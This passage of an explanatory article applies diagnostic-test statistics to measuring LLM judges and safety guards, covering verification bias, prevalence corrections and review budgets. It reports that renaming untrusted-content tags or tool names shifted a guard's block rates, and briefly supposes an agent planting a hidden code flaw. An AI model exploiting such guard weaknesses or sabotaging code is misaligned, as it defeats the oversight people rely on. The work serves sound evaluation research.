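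Intermediate cases can make up a large share of a sample. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* evaluated COVID antibody tests on a random population sample. To illustrate the effect of using only clear-cut cases, the researchers removed everyone with an intermediate result on the reference test, which excluded 241 of 856 observations (28%).

Usher-Smith and colleagues show the practical consequences with an invented test for bacterial infection. In a case-control study comparing 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a study of the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with symptoms of infection have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by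 the first study's figures and 50% by the second's. Adjusting for prevalence does not remove this difference, because both calculations already use 10%.

Many AI safety test sets have a two-gate design, in which unsafe and safe cases come from different sources. A developer might take unsafe cases from a red team and safe ones from ordinary chats, because each case can then be labelled by its source without further work. The prevalence of unsafe cases in such a set is also arbitrary. Kohn and colleagues criticise a study that matched 63 patients with a spinal abscess to 126 controls and reported a positive predictive value of 83% for a group of symptoms. That figure applies only where a third of similar patients have an abscess. The precision of a safety classifier (another name for positive predictive value) has the same weakness when the test set's designers chose the ratio of unsafe to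 safe cases.

Rutjes (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, says that two-gate studies may help in the early investigation of a test but should closely mimic single-gate studies when the aim is an overall evaluation. Kohn and colleagues add that even a design that inflates measured accuracy can support a negative conclusion about a test. A judge that often flags plainly harmless outputs will almost certainly do worse on sensitive ones.

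### How large the distortion is

Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, cite two attempts to measure how study design affects reported accuracy across many published studies. Both used existing meta-analyses to compare the diagnostic odds ratios of studies with a given flaw to those of studies of the same test without it. The result is a *relative diagnostic odds ratio*, which is above 1 if the flawed studies reported higher accuracy.

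Lijmer and colleagues (1999) examined 184 studies of 218 tests. Case-control studies had odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those in studies of ordinary clinical populations, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 4.5. A test with 86% sensitivity and specificity has an odds ratio of about 36. Tripling it to 108 would make both appear to be 91%.

The second analysis, from 2006, covered 487 studies in 31 other meta-analyses and adjusted for several design features at once. It found a ratio of 4.9 for studies of severe cases and healthy controls, but the interval was wide (0.6 to 37) because only five studies, in two meta-analyses, had this design. The distortion was severe for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. Less obvious kinds of selection also changed measured accuracy. The ratio was 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) for studies that did not enrol patients consecutively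 and 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) for those that collected their data retrospectively. Tests looked worse in studies that enrolled patients because a doctor had referred them for the index test, with a ratio of 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9).

Neither analysis gives a correction factor, because the case-control studies may have differed from the others in unrecorded ways and the size of the effect varied from test to test. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence that case-control designs and disease severity affect results, generally with stronger effects on sensitivity than on specificity. But a recent meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, found little change after dropping four studies with obvious control groups. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80%, but the interval ran from 59% to 92%, so a substantial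 distortion could have gone undetected. A reviewer who finds a two-gate study of an LLM judge should therefore expect an inflated result, but shouldn't simply divide its odds ratio by three.

### LLM judges on clear and ambiguous items

A recent experiment shows how much an LLM judge's accuracy can vary between items. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models grade 600 answers to hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answers provided. They combined the models with different prompts and levels of reasoning effort to make 60 judge designs, then grouped the items by how much the designs agreed on them.

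| Agreement among the 60 designs | Items | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 429 | 100% by construction |
| At least 90% but not unanimous | 124 | 96.5% |
| Below 90% | 47 | 64.4% |
| All items | 600 | 96.5% |

The 47 ambiguous items make up 8% of the set but account for 79% of the errors. Part of this contrast results from the labeling method. Where at least 90% of the designs agreed, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the true label, so average accuracy on those items could not fall below 90%. They labeled only the 47 ambiguous items by hand. Fewer than 90% of the designs agreed on each of these, so average accuracy on them had to be below 90%, whatever the labels. The method would also count a mistake as correct if nearly all the designs made it.

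The share of ambiguous items in a test set can change the gap between models as well as their scores. On all 600 items, the open-weight model gpt-oss 120b was right 97.9% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 94.1%. On the ambiguous items, they scored 81.4% and 33.7%. If 30% of the items were ambiguous instead of 8%, and each model's accuracy on ambiguous and unambiguous items stayed the same, the overall scores would be about 94% and 80%, and the gap would grow from 4 points to 14. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have had particular trouble with this set, because another Gemini model wrote the answers and nearly all of Flash's errors were wrong answers that it accepted.

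In the same paper, annotators rated sentences on a seven-point scale and agreed more about sentiment than about toxicity (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity, where 1 is perfect agreement). The average error per sentence exceeded half a point for 3% of judge designs on sentiment and 83% on toxicity. This fits the idea that judges do worse where people disagree, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

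### When surface features give the label away

If safe and unsafe cases come from different sources, they can also differ in ways unrelated to safety. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, looked for such differences in three datasets of agent behaviour by checking how well crude rules could recover the labels without judging whether an action was safe. Two of the datasets are used to test *guards*, programs that approve or block an agent's actions.

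The first dataset was a public sample from LinuxArena, with 176 attacks and 400 honest sessions in which agents typed commands. Average command length alone separated the two groups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.910, meaning that a randomly chosen attack has shorter commands than a randomly chosen honest session 91% of the time.

The researchers built a table of each tool's most common label for 1,220 steps derived from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. This lookup table reached an F1 score of 0.901 on new interactions from familiar domains but only 0.495 on unfamiliar domains, because few tools appear in more than one domain. A guard that had learned the same associations would score very well on a random split of the data but could fail in a new domain.

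The third dataset, derived from AgentHarm, shows how the unit of analysis changes the mix of safe and unsafe cases. Harmful tasks averaged 7.29 steps and benign ones 1.65, so 525 of the 731 steps were unsafe. A rule that labels every step unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.836 on this set, although it can't tell safe steps from unsafe ones. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger weighted each task equally, the F1 score of the guard TS-Guard fell from 0.902 to 0.719. The average of its sensitivity and specificity rose slightly, from 75% to 78%, so F1 fell because the mix changed, not because the guard got worse at telling safe from unsafe.

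A guard doesn't necessarily rely on a clue just because that clue makes the label easy to guess. Among LinuxArena sessions with similar command lengths, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 still separated attacks from honest work well. To test guards directly, the researchers edited 64 AgentDojo steps while trying to keep the action the same. Claude Haiku 4.5's block rate fell by 8.3 percentage points when they renamed a tag around untrusted content, and rose by 11.5 points when they replaced the tools' names with meaningless ones. All the changes in its decisions were on steps labelled safe. Neither edit had much effect on GPT-5.6 Luna.

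Demirkiran and Ernstberger do not conclude that the benchmarks are broken, since some of the clues are relevant to safety. For instance, a tag on untrusted content identifies where the content came from. But a reviewer can run a crude rule on any two-gate dataset with little effort, and if a guard scores no better than the rule, its score is very weak evidence of the guard's ability.

### A gap of 61 points in medical advice

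A gap between accuracy on a test and accuracy in real use can have causes other than the choice of cases. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 study by Bean and colleagues in which people used a language model as a medical assistant. The model reached 95% accuracy when it diagnosed cases from descriptions written by doctors, with one question and one answer. After a conversation with the model, only 34% of people could name the right condition, and they did no better than people who had no model.

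Raman and colleagues attribute 12 of the 61 points to the difference between doctors' descriptions and patients' own questions, 19 to the conversation and 30 to what people did with the advice. Only the 12 points are a spectrum effect, because the conversation changes how the test is run and people's use of the advice changes the outcome from the model's diagnosis to the person's. More realistic questions would therefore close only about a fifth of the gap. That share is uncertain if the causes interact, as they would if vague questions did less harm when the model could ask for details.

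### Remedies and their assumptions

The most direct remedy is to sample cases at random from the setting where people will use the test. This assumes that future use will resemble the period sampled, which is often a safer assumption in medicine than in AI evaluation, because a disease doesn't usually change in response to a diagnostic test. When a filter blocks a request, people who want the harmful output will rephrase it. The mix of requests then shifts towards those the filter misses, so developers need to repeat the sampling.

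Random samples are also expensive when violations are rare. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, propose a cheaper design for medicine. They drew both cases and controls from one group of 1,295 consecutive patients with suspected blood clots, so everyone had entered the study the same way. This saves money if the index test is expensive and the researchers already know who has the disease. With LLM judges, verdicts are usually cheap and expert labels expensive, so the design would be more useful for an index test such as a lengthy manual audit.

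Developers can also report accuracy separately for each level of difficulty. A reader who knows that the judge catches 98% of blatant violations and 60% of borderline ones can estimate the share it would catch in a different mix. This requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the judge's results. Human annotators could rate each case before the judge sees it. Grouping cases by how much judges disagree is less suitable, because that disagreement partly reflects the judges' errors.

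If the test set has the wrong mix, an analyst can reweight the results to match the target setting:

sensitivity in use = sum over groups of (group's share of violations in use × sensitivity in that group)

Suppose the test set has 500 violations. The judge catches 441 of 450 blatant ones and 30 of 50 borderline ones, so its raw sensitivity is 94%, with a 95% interval of about 92% to 96%. Reweighting these results to a mix of 30% blatant and 70% borderline violations gives a sensitivity of 71%. The interval widens to about 62% to 81% because the 50 borderline cases now carry 70% of the weight. With 250 violations of each kind, the reweighted interval would be about 67% to 76% for the same number of labels.

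Reweighting assumes that the judge performs as well on each group in use as it did in the test set. If real borderline violations are subtler than those in the test set, and the judge catches only 50% of them, its sensitivity in use is 64%. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of violation that are missing from the test set.

The analyst must also know the mix of violations in use, which is hard to learn from the judge's flags. In the example, 30% of violations in use are blatant, but 41% of the violations the judge catches are blatant. An analyst who took the mix from caught violations would estimate a sensitivity of 76% instead of 71%. To avoid this form of verification bias, the analyst has to check some of the outputs that the judge cleared.

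## When only some outputs are checked against the truth

Because most of the outputs that a good judge clears are fine, a team may pay experts to review everything the judge flags but only a few of the rest. Suppose an LLM judge grades 10,000 agent transcripts and flags 500. Experts review all 500 and confirm that 400 are unsafe. They also review a random 200 of the 9,500 cleared transcripts and find 4 unsafe.

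| | Unsafe | Safe | Reviewed | All transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 400 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Judge clears | 4 | 196 | 200 | 9,500 |

An analyst who uses only the 700 reviewed transcripts gets a sensitivity of 400/404, or 99.0%, and a specificity of 196/296, or 66.2%. Both are far from the corrected figures of 67.8% and 98.9%, which are derived below. The reviewed set contains every flagged transcript but only about 1 in 48 of the cleared ones, so it leaves out most of the judge's misses and most of its correct clearances.

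This mistake was common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that their authors had not recognised. Another review found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

### How incomplete checking distorts accuracy

The example shows *partial verification*, where some cases are never checked against the reference standard and drop out of the analysis. Other faults in checking have different effects, and the table gives the usual direction of each, mostly following Kohn and colleagues.

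| Fault | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Partial verification: experts check flagged cases more often, and the analysis drops unchecked ones | Too high | Too low |
| Differential verification: flagged and cleared cases get different reference standards | Too high if the check on cleared cases overlooks harm; too low if harm shows only later | Same direction as sensitivity |
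| Incorporation: the index test helps to decide the "true" label | Too high | Too high |
| Unblinded labelling: labellers know the index test's result | Too high | Too high |
| Re-checking only the disagreements | Moves up or stays the same | Moves up or stays the same |

Partial verification was extreme in a study of 1,366 children who all had their appendix removed. Surgeons seldom operated on children without pain in the lower right abdomen, so the study left out nearly all the children who had neither that pain nor appendicitis. As a result, the pain appeared to be 96% sensitive and 5% specific for appendicitis, which would make it useless as a sign.

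In *differential verification*, every case gets some check, but the type of check depends on the index test's result. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of whether patients with an injured elbow could straighten it. All 647 who could not straighten it had an X-ray. Of the 311 who could, only 58 had an X-ray, and doctors followed up the other 253 to see whether problems developed. The study found 5 missed fractures, but Kohn and colleagues estimate that X-rays for everyone would have found about 6 more.

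An AI developer would have the same problem if experts reviewed flagged transcripts while cleared ones counted as safe unless a user complained. In the example above, about 190 of the cleared transcripts are unsafe. If complaints revealed only 40 of them, sensitivity would appear to be 400/440, or 91%, instead of 68%. The bias can also go the other way. Suppose an agent plants a flaw in some code, and experts can't see the flaw at first, but it causes a failure months later. Flagging the transcript would count as a false positive because the experts would find nothing wrong, while clearing it would count as a false negative once the failure appeared.

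*Incorporation* makes the comparison partly circular. If a panel of models votes on the true label and the judge under test is on the panel, its vote inflates its agreement with the panel. The study of 60 judge designs in the previous section had this problem on most of its items, because the designs' own majority verdict served as the label.

Labellers who can see the judge's verdict may introduce the same circularity by deferring to it, so QUADAS-3 includes a question about blinding. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found signs of a related effect when people labelled job postings as remote or not. Their labels tracked pay about three times as steeply when salaries were visible as when they read the same 200 postings with salaries hidden. The difference was only just statistically significant, and a language model that read the postings both ways showed no such effect.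 Blinding can also remove information that labellers need. Farahat's first blinded sheets left out every sentence that mentioned pay, and in 6% to 12% of postings this also removed the information about remote work.

Re-checking only the cases where two tests disagree can turn disagreements into agreements, but it misses the cases where both tests were wrong. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses and, for four of the viruses, ran a third test on the specimens where the first two disagreed. It then used the result given by two of the three tests as the reference.

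In the earlier example of 500 chatbot outputs, the judge and the experts disagreed on 60. Suppose the developer settles each of those 60 by tossing a coin. On average, 20 of the 40 false positives become true positives and 10 of the 20 false negatives become true negatives. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 100/110, or 91%, and specificity from 90% to 370/390, or 95%, even though the coin tosses provide no information about safety.

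A better re-check could bring the labels closer to the truth, but the developer would need to apply it to a random sample of the agreements as well. The developer could instead keep the original figures and report the investigation separately, as *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* did.

### The Begg-Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published a simple correction for partial verification in 1983. It starts from the fact that the judge's verdict is known for all 10,000 transcripts, even though the truth is not. Let *F* be the share of transcripts that the judge flags, *v* the share of flagged transcripts that are unsafe (the positive predictive value), and *m* the share of cleared transcripts that are unsafe. The unsafe transcripts that the judge catches then make up *F* × *v* of the total, and those it misses make up (1 − *F*) × *m*. Therefore:

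sensitivity = *Fv* / [*Fv* + (1 − *F*)*m*]

specificity = (1 − *F*)(1 − *m*) / [(1 − *F*)(1 − *m*) + *F*(1 − *v*)]

The analyst estimates *v* and *m* from the reviewed transcripts. This works if, among transcripts with the same verdict, selection for review is unrelated to whether they are unsafe. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* likewise notes that predictive values stay unbiased when selection depends only on the index test's result, but not when it also depends on other information about the patient.

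In the example, *F* is 0.05, *v* is 0.80 and *m* is 4/200, or 0.02. Sensitivity is 0.040/(0.040 + 0.019), or 67.8%, and specificity is 0.931/(0.931 + 0.010), or 98.9%. Repeating the calculation with whole numbers of transcripts fills in the missing part of the table.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Judge clears | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

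The correction can also matter in real data. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a needle test for breast cancer, the correction lowered estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86% but hardly changed specificity.

The assumption about selection is often doubtful in medicine, because doctors order further tests for patients who look ill. Checking negatives at random can also be unethical. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 55 had an angiogram, an invasive X-ray of the blood vessels. Five of the 55 had a clot. None of the other 76 developed one during follow-up, so the study could report that up to 96% of the 131 were free of clots. If the 76 had clots as often as the 55, the true figure would be about 91%.

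AI developers can usually make the assumption hold by design, by choosing at random which cleared transcripts to review. They can do this because reading a transcript harms nobody if the developer protects the user's privacy.

It fails if reviewers choose the cleared transcripts that look suspicious. Suppose users complained about 300 of the 9,500 cleared transcripts, and experts review all 300 and find 30 unsafe. Applying that 10% rate to every cleared transcript would give 950 misses and a sensitivity of 30%. Estimating misses separately for the two groups fixes this. If a random 200 of the other 9,200 contain 2 unsafe transcripts, the estimate is 30 + 92 = 122 misses, and sensitivity is 77%.

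When several filters decide which cases get reviewed, the analyst can group the cases by their combination of verdicts. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this approach for three prostate cancer screening tests. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* found 48 statistical methods of correcting for missing verification. Some allow selection to depend on the unknown truth, but they need further assumptions that the data usually can't test, so a random sample is a safer basis for an estimate.

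### Why a few misses make a large difference

The corrected sensitivity of 67.8% depends heavily on the 4 unsafe transcripts among the 200, because each represents 47.5 transcripts in the full set. If the experts had found 3, the estimate would be 74%, and if they had found 5, it would be 63%.

The exact 95% interval for 4 out of 200 is 0.55% to 5.04%, or between 52 and 479 misses among the 9,500 cleared transcripts. Sensitivity could therefore be from 46% (400/879) to 88% (400/452). Specificity stays at about 99% because a few hundred transcripts barely change a total of more than 9,000 safe ones.

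Sensitivity remains uncertain even when the check finds no misses. If all 200 of the cleared transcripts that were checked had been safe, the correction would give a sensitivity of 100%. But by a standard approximation, the *rule of three*, the upper 95% limit for zero events in *n* trials is about 3/*n*. Here that is 1.5% of all cleared transcripts, or about 143 misses, so sensitivity could be as low as 74%.

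Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show that the correction can be very unstable. They simulated 5,000 people, 10% of whom had a disease, and a test whose true area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.750. They kept the true disease status for only about 10% of the people, mostly those with high test scores, and applied the correction. In five repetitions on the same 5,000 people, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852, while the number of verified disease cases among people with below-median scores varied only from 0 to 4.

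The corrected estimates averaged 0.758 over 2,000 simulations, which was nearly right. But the middle 95% ran from 0.577 to 0.860, compared with 0.728 to 0.774 when everyone's status was known. Cronin and Vickers compare the correction's precision to that of a fully verified study of just 100 people.

Checking more people did not help if the checks were spread too unevenly across scores. Verifying 60% of people but almost none with low scores still left a range of 0.552 to 0.819. Verifying only 10%, but more evenly across scores, narrowed it to 0.677 to 0.820.

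Resampling the data (the *bootstrap*) can't solve this problem, because it never produces a kind of miss that the reviewers didn't find. Cronin and Vickers cite a cervical cancer screening study that found no misses among the women it verified and reported 100% sensitivity after correction. A single miss would have lowered the figure to 70%.

### A production judge whose warnings went nowhere

A review confined to flagged cases has nothing to check if the system flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate reported no failures. Human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as errors in the customer's cart or in confirming an order. The gate's sensitivity to these defects was therefore 0% (95% interval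 0% to 14%). The Rogan-Gladen correction could not recover the true defect rate from a gate that reported no defects.

The LLM judge behind the gate had flagged many of the problems. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate passed all 220. The gate checked only for crashes, missing replies and violations of a few fixed rules, and it never used the judge's scores. The scoring rubric also had no suitable category for problems with order confirmation or the state of the cart, so the judge filed 113 of its 114 notes on these under "brand voice".

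So the 0% is the gate's sensitivity. The judge's own sensitivity is unknown but clearly higher, and a study that used "the judge" for both the gate and the model would attribute a fault in the surrounding software to the model. The developer needs to define the index test as whatever triggers action in practice.

The human review was probably incomplete too. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations independently, without seeing the judge's output. One reported defects in 15 and the other in 9. In 7 of the 8 conversations where they disagreed, one of them had found a real defect that the other missed. A single analyst identified the 23 defects in the larger batch, so the true number may be higher. The gate might also do better on ordinary traffic, because the test conversations over-represented complicated orders.

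### Checking the uncertain cases

Many teams have people check the outputs a classifier is least confident about. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) did this in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, a study of whether chatbots refuse to write justifications for digital abuse. A classifier labelled about 85% of the 9,600 outputs. One person, who could not see its predictions, checked the other 15%, mainly outputs with low confidence scores or from groups with unusual results. The person and the classifier agreed on 97.2% of these.

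This is an efficient way to find and fix errors, but it doesn't measure how many remain. The classifier may have done better on the unchecked outputs, because they were mostly easier, but it may also have made confident mistakes there that this procedure would rarely catch.

The study's main findings concern two models that usually refused, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lyu and colleagues had two more coders check all 196 outputs from these models that the first stage had labelled non-refusals, and the coders confirmed every one. They did not systematically check the 3,004 outputs labelled refusals. If 1% of those were non-refusals, the total would rise from 196 to 226. Claude's count would rise from 54 to about 69, an increase of more than a quarter.

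Checking a random sample of 300 refusals would have settled much of this. If none were errors, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 30 missed non-refusals. The sample would also need to cover each type of relationship in the prompts, because the study's central claim is that the models refuse less often when the victim is an intimate partner.

### Two audits of the cases a model rejected

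Li, Sha and Chen (2026) did sample the rejected cases in *TENSORBOUND*. They used language models to search 7,509 public records for a particular kind of bug in the software that runs AI models, and the models rejected 6,729. Two people independently read a random 600 of the rejected records, without seeing the models' decisions, and found 4 that described such bugs.

In the sample, 99.3% of the screen's rejections were correct. But an error rate of 4 in 600 implies that the screen missed about 45 bug reports among all the rejected records (95% interval 14 to 111). People had confirmed 264 bug reports among the records that passed, so the screen's estimated sensitivity was 264/(264 + 45), or 85.5% (95% interval 70.4% to 95.0%).

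Li and colleagues set a target in advance that at least 95% of rejections be correct, and the screen met it easily. That target was too lenient to guarantee good sensitivity. If 5% of the rejected records had been bug reports, the screen would have missed 336 bug reports and its sensitivity would have been only 44%. When the condition being screened for is rare, a developer should set a target for sensitivity itself.

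Farahat audited both the positive and negative labels from a language model that classified 35,618 job postings as remote or not. Readers checked 650 of the postings blind. About 95% of the postings that the model flagged as remote were remote according to their text, so checking only flagged postings would have made the labels look reliable. But the model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote. Some of these misses were unavoidable for a model that reads only the text, because about half of the missed postings didn't say where the work took place.

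Within groups of similar jobs, the postings the model missed also paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. As a result, the model's labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. About two-thirds of that error came from which postings the model missed rather than how many. A safety judge could have a similar problem if it catches crude violations and misses skilled ones. Reviewers should therefore record the severity of each miss they find.

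Most of the postings were in a group that the model had not flagged and that contained no keywords about remote work. Readers checked 336 of these 28,500 postings and found no remote jobs, which limits the share of remote jobs in the group to less than 0.9%. A share just under 0.9% would still mean about 250 missed postings.

### Dividing a review budget

The 700 reviews in the opening example went mostly to flagged transcripts, which is a poor division if the aim is to measure sensitivity. Let *a* be the number of flagged transcripts reviewed and *b* the number of cleared ones. If both are random samples, the variance of the log odds of sensitivity is approximately

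(1 − *v*)/(*av*) + (1 − *m*)/(*bm*)

For a fixed total, this is smallest when

*a* : *b* = √[(1 − *v*)/*v*] : √[(1 − *m*)/*m*]

With *v* = 0.80 and *m* = 0.02, the ratio is 0.5 to 7, or 1 to 14. The developer should review about 47 flagged transcripts and 653 cleared ones. The experts would then expect to find about 13 misses instead of 4, and the interval for sensitivity would narrow from 46%–88% to roughly 55%–79%. The estimate of *v* would be less precise, but specificity would stay close to 99%.

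People may have to read every flagged transcript anyway to decide what to do about it. Those reviews are then part of running the system, so the whole measurement budget can go to checking the cleared transcripts.

The developer can improve the estimate further by dividing the cleared transcripts according to the judge's score. Suppose 500 of them scored just below the threshold and 20% of those are unsafe, while only 1% of the other 9,000 are. A rule known as *Neyman allocation* gives each group a number of reviews in proportion to

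group size × √[*p*(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of the group that is unsafe. Of 653 reviews, about 119 would go to the borderline group and 534 to the rest. This lowers the standard error of the estimated number of misses from 52 to 43, which would otherwise take almost 50% more reviews. Reviewing only the borderline group would leave 90 of the 190 misses out of reach.

The developer doesn't know these shares at the start, so Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 cases drawn from all groups, then a second round based on the results. If the pilot finds no errors in a group, the developer should plan with the upper limit from the rule of three instead of zero. Otherwise the formula would assign no further reviews to that group, even if it is the largest.

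Random review becomes impractical when misses are very rare. If 100 of a million cleared transcripts are unsafe, 700 random reviews will probably find none, and the upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 4,300 misses. A developer can instead plant transcripts known to be unsafe and count how many the judge flags. This measures sensitivity directly, but only for the kinds of unsafe behaviour the developer thought to plant.

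## Correcting a measured rate for the grader's errors

If a judge labels 12% of a chatbot's outputs as unsafe, a developer who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can use them to correct that failure rate.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

If θ is the true failure rate, the earlier formula for the share of outputs that a judge flags on average, p, rearranges to

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

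and solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is *Youden's index*, or *J*, which measures how much more often the judge flags an unsafe output than a safe one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator.

With 12% of outputs flagged and a sensitivity of 80%, the result depends heavily on specificity.

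| Specificity | Calculation | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.07/0.75 | 9.3% |
| 90% | 0.02/0.70 | 2.9% |
| 88% | 0/0.68 | 0% |
| 85% | −0.03/0.65 | −4.6% |

If a grader flags 12% of outputs and its specificity is 88%, false alarms would account for all the flags. Sensitivity matters much less here. At 95% specificity, raising sensitivity from 70% to 90% only lowers the corrected rate from 10.8% to 8.2%. When failures are rare, nearly all the outputs are safe, so even a small false-alarm rate produces a large share of the flags.

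### Intervals that include the calibration labels

The developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, which is a set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If *n* is the number of outputs the judge graded, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe outputs in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

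[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / *J*²

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Suppose the judge grades 2,000 outputs and flags 12%, and the calibration set has 100 unsafe and 100 safe outputs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The usual interval around the raw rate is 10.6% to 13.4%, which doesn't even include the corrected rate of 9.3%. The corrected interval is 3.7% to 14.9%. The full method also adds one success and one failure to each calibration count, so that small samples don't look too certain, and this gives 2.1% to 14.2%.

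About 85% of the variance comes from the specificity term. Having the judge grade a million outputs would therefore barely help, since the simpler interval would still run from 4.1% to 14.6%. A better division of the 200 labels helps a little more. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive the best ratio of unsafe to safe outputs as

θ√[Se(1 − Se)] : (1 − θ)√[Sp(1 − Sp)]

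Here that means 32 unsafe and 168 safe outputs, and the interval narrows to 4.6–14.1%. The developer doesn't know these quantities in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind.

The developer could also ignore the judge and have people label 200 random outputs. At a true rate of 9.3%, the interval would be about 5.3% to 13.4%, which is narrower than the corrected one. This approach would also save the work of finding enough unsafe outputs for calibration, since finding 100 at random would mean reading more than 1,000 outputs.

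Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using, assuming that it can grade unlimited outputs for free. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, even when the true rate is 50%. At a true rate of 10%, both must be above about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

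Choi and colleagues had eight models grade each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and found that only 6 of the 56 pairings would save human labels. None would on a benchmark with images. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but using those verdicts to estimate GPT-5.5's score would take four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

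### Estimators that get more from the same labels

The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If people labelled a random sample of the outputs under test, the share they called unsafe is also direct evidence about the true rate, which the estimator does not use. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the estimator with several methods that do use this evidence.

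Suppose there are 2,000 outputs and people label a random 200. The judge flags 28 of the 200, of which 18 are unsafe, and clears the other 172, of which 4 are unsafe. So the judge's rate in this sample is 14% and the human rate is 11%. On the other 1,800 outputs, the judge flags 12%.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) subtracts the judge's average error in the labelled sample from its rate on the rest: 12% − (14% − 11%) = 9.0%. A refinement, PPI++, starts from the human rate and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's two rates, multiplied by a weight λ:

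11% + λ × (12% − 14%)

The weight that minimises the variance is about 0.56 here, which gives 9.9%. With a useless judge, the weight approaches zero and the estimate approaches the human rate.

The *influence-function* estimator replaces each verdict with the share of unsafe outputs among the outputs people checked that had that verdict. Each flag counts as 18/28 of an unsafe output and each clearance as 4/172, the same predictive values that the Begg-Greenes correction uses. The average over all 2,000 outputs is again 9.9%.

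| Method | Estimate from this sample | Typical 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 11.0% | ±4.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8.4% | ±4.9 points |
| PPI | 9.0% | ±3.8 points |
| PPI++ or influence function | 9.9% | ±3.1 points |

The margins are for a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity and a true rate of 9.3%. Chen and colleagues prove that the last three rows keep their order in large samples for any judge that is better than chance but imperfect. PPI++, the influence-function estimator and maximum likelihood are then equally precise, PPI is less precise, and Rogan-Gladen is the least precise.

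Another test of the methods used votes from Chatbot Arena, with 10% of the votes as calibration labels. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were on average 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the best methods and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. But the calibration samples contained only 41 to 49 votes, and the standard formula gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 from that many votes alone, with no judge. The judges had a *J* between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts added little information.

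When labels are few, another option is to rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) fits the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the human labels support. This adds some bias but lowers the variance. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when combined with grouping outputs by the judge's confidence.

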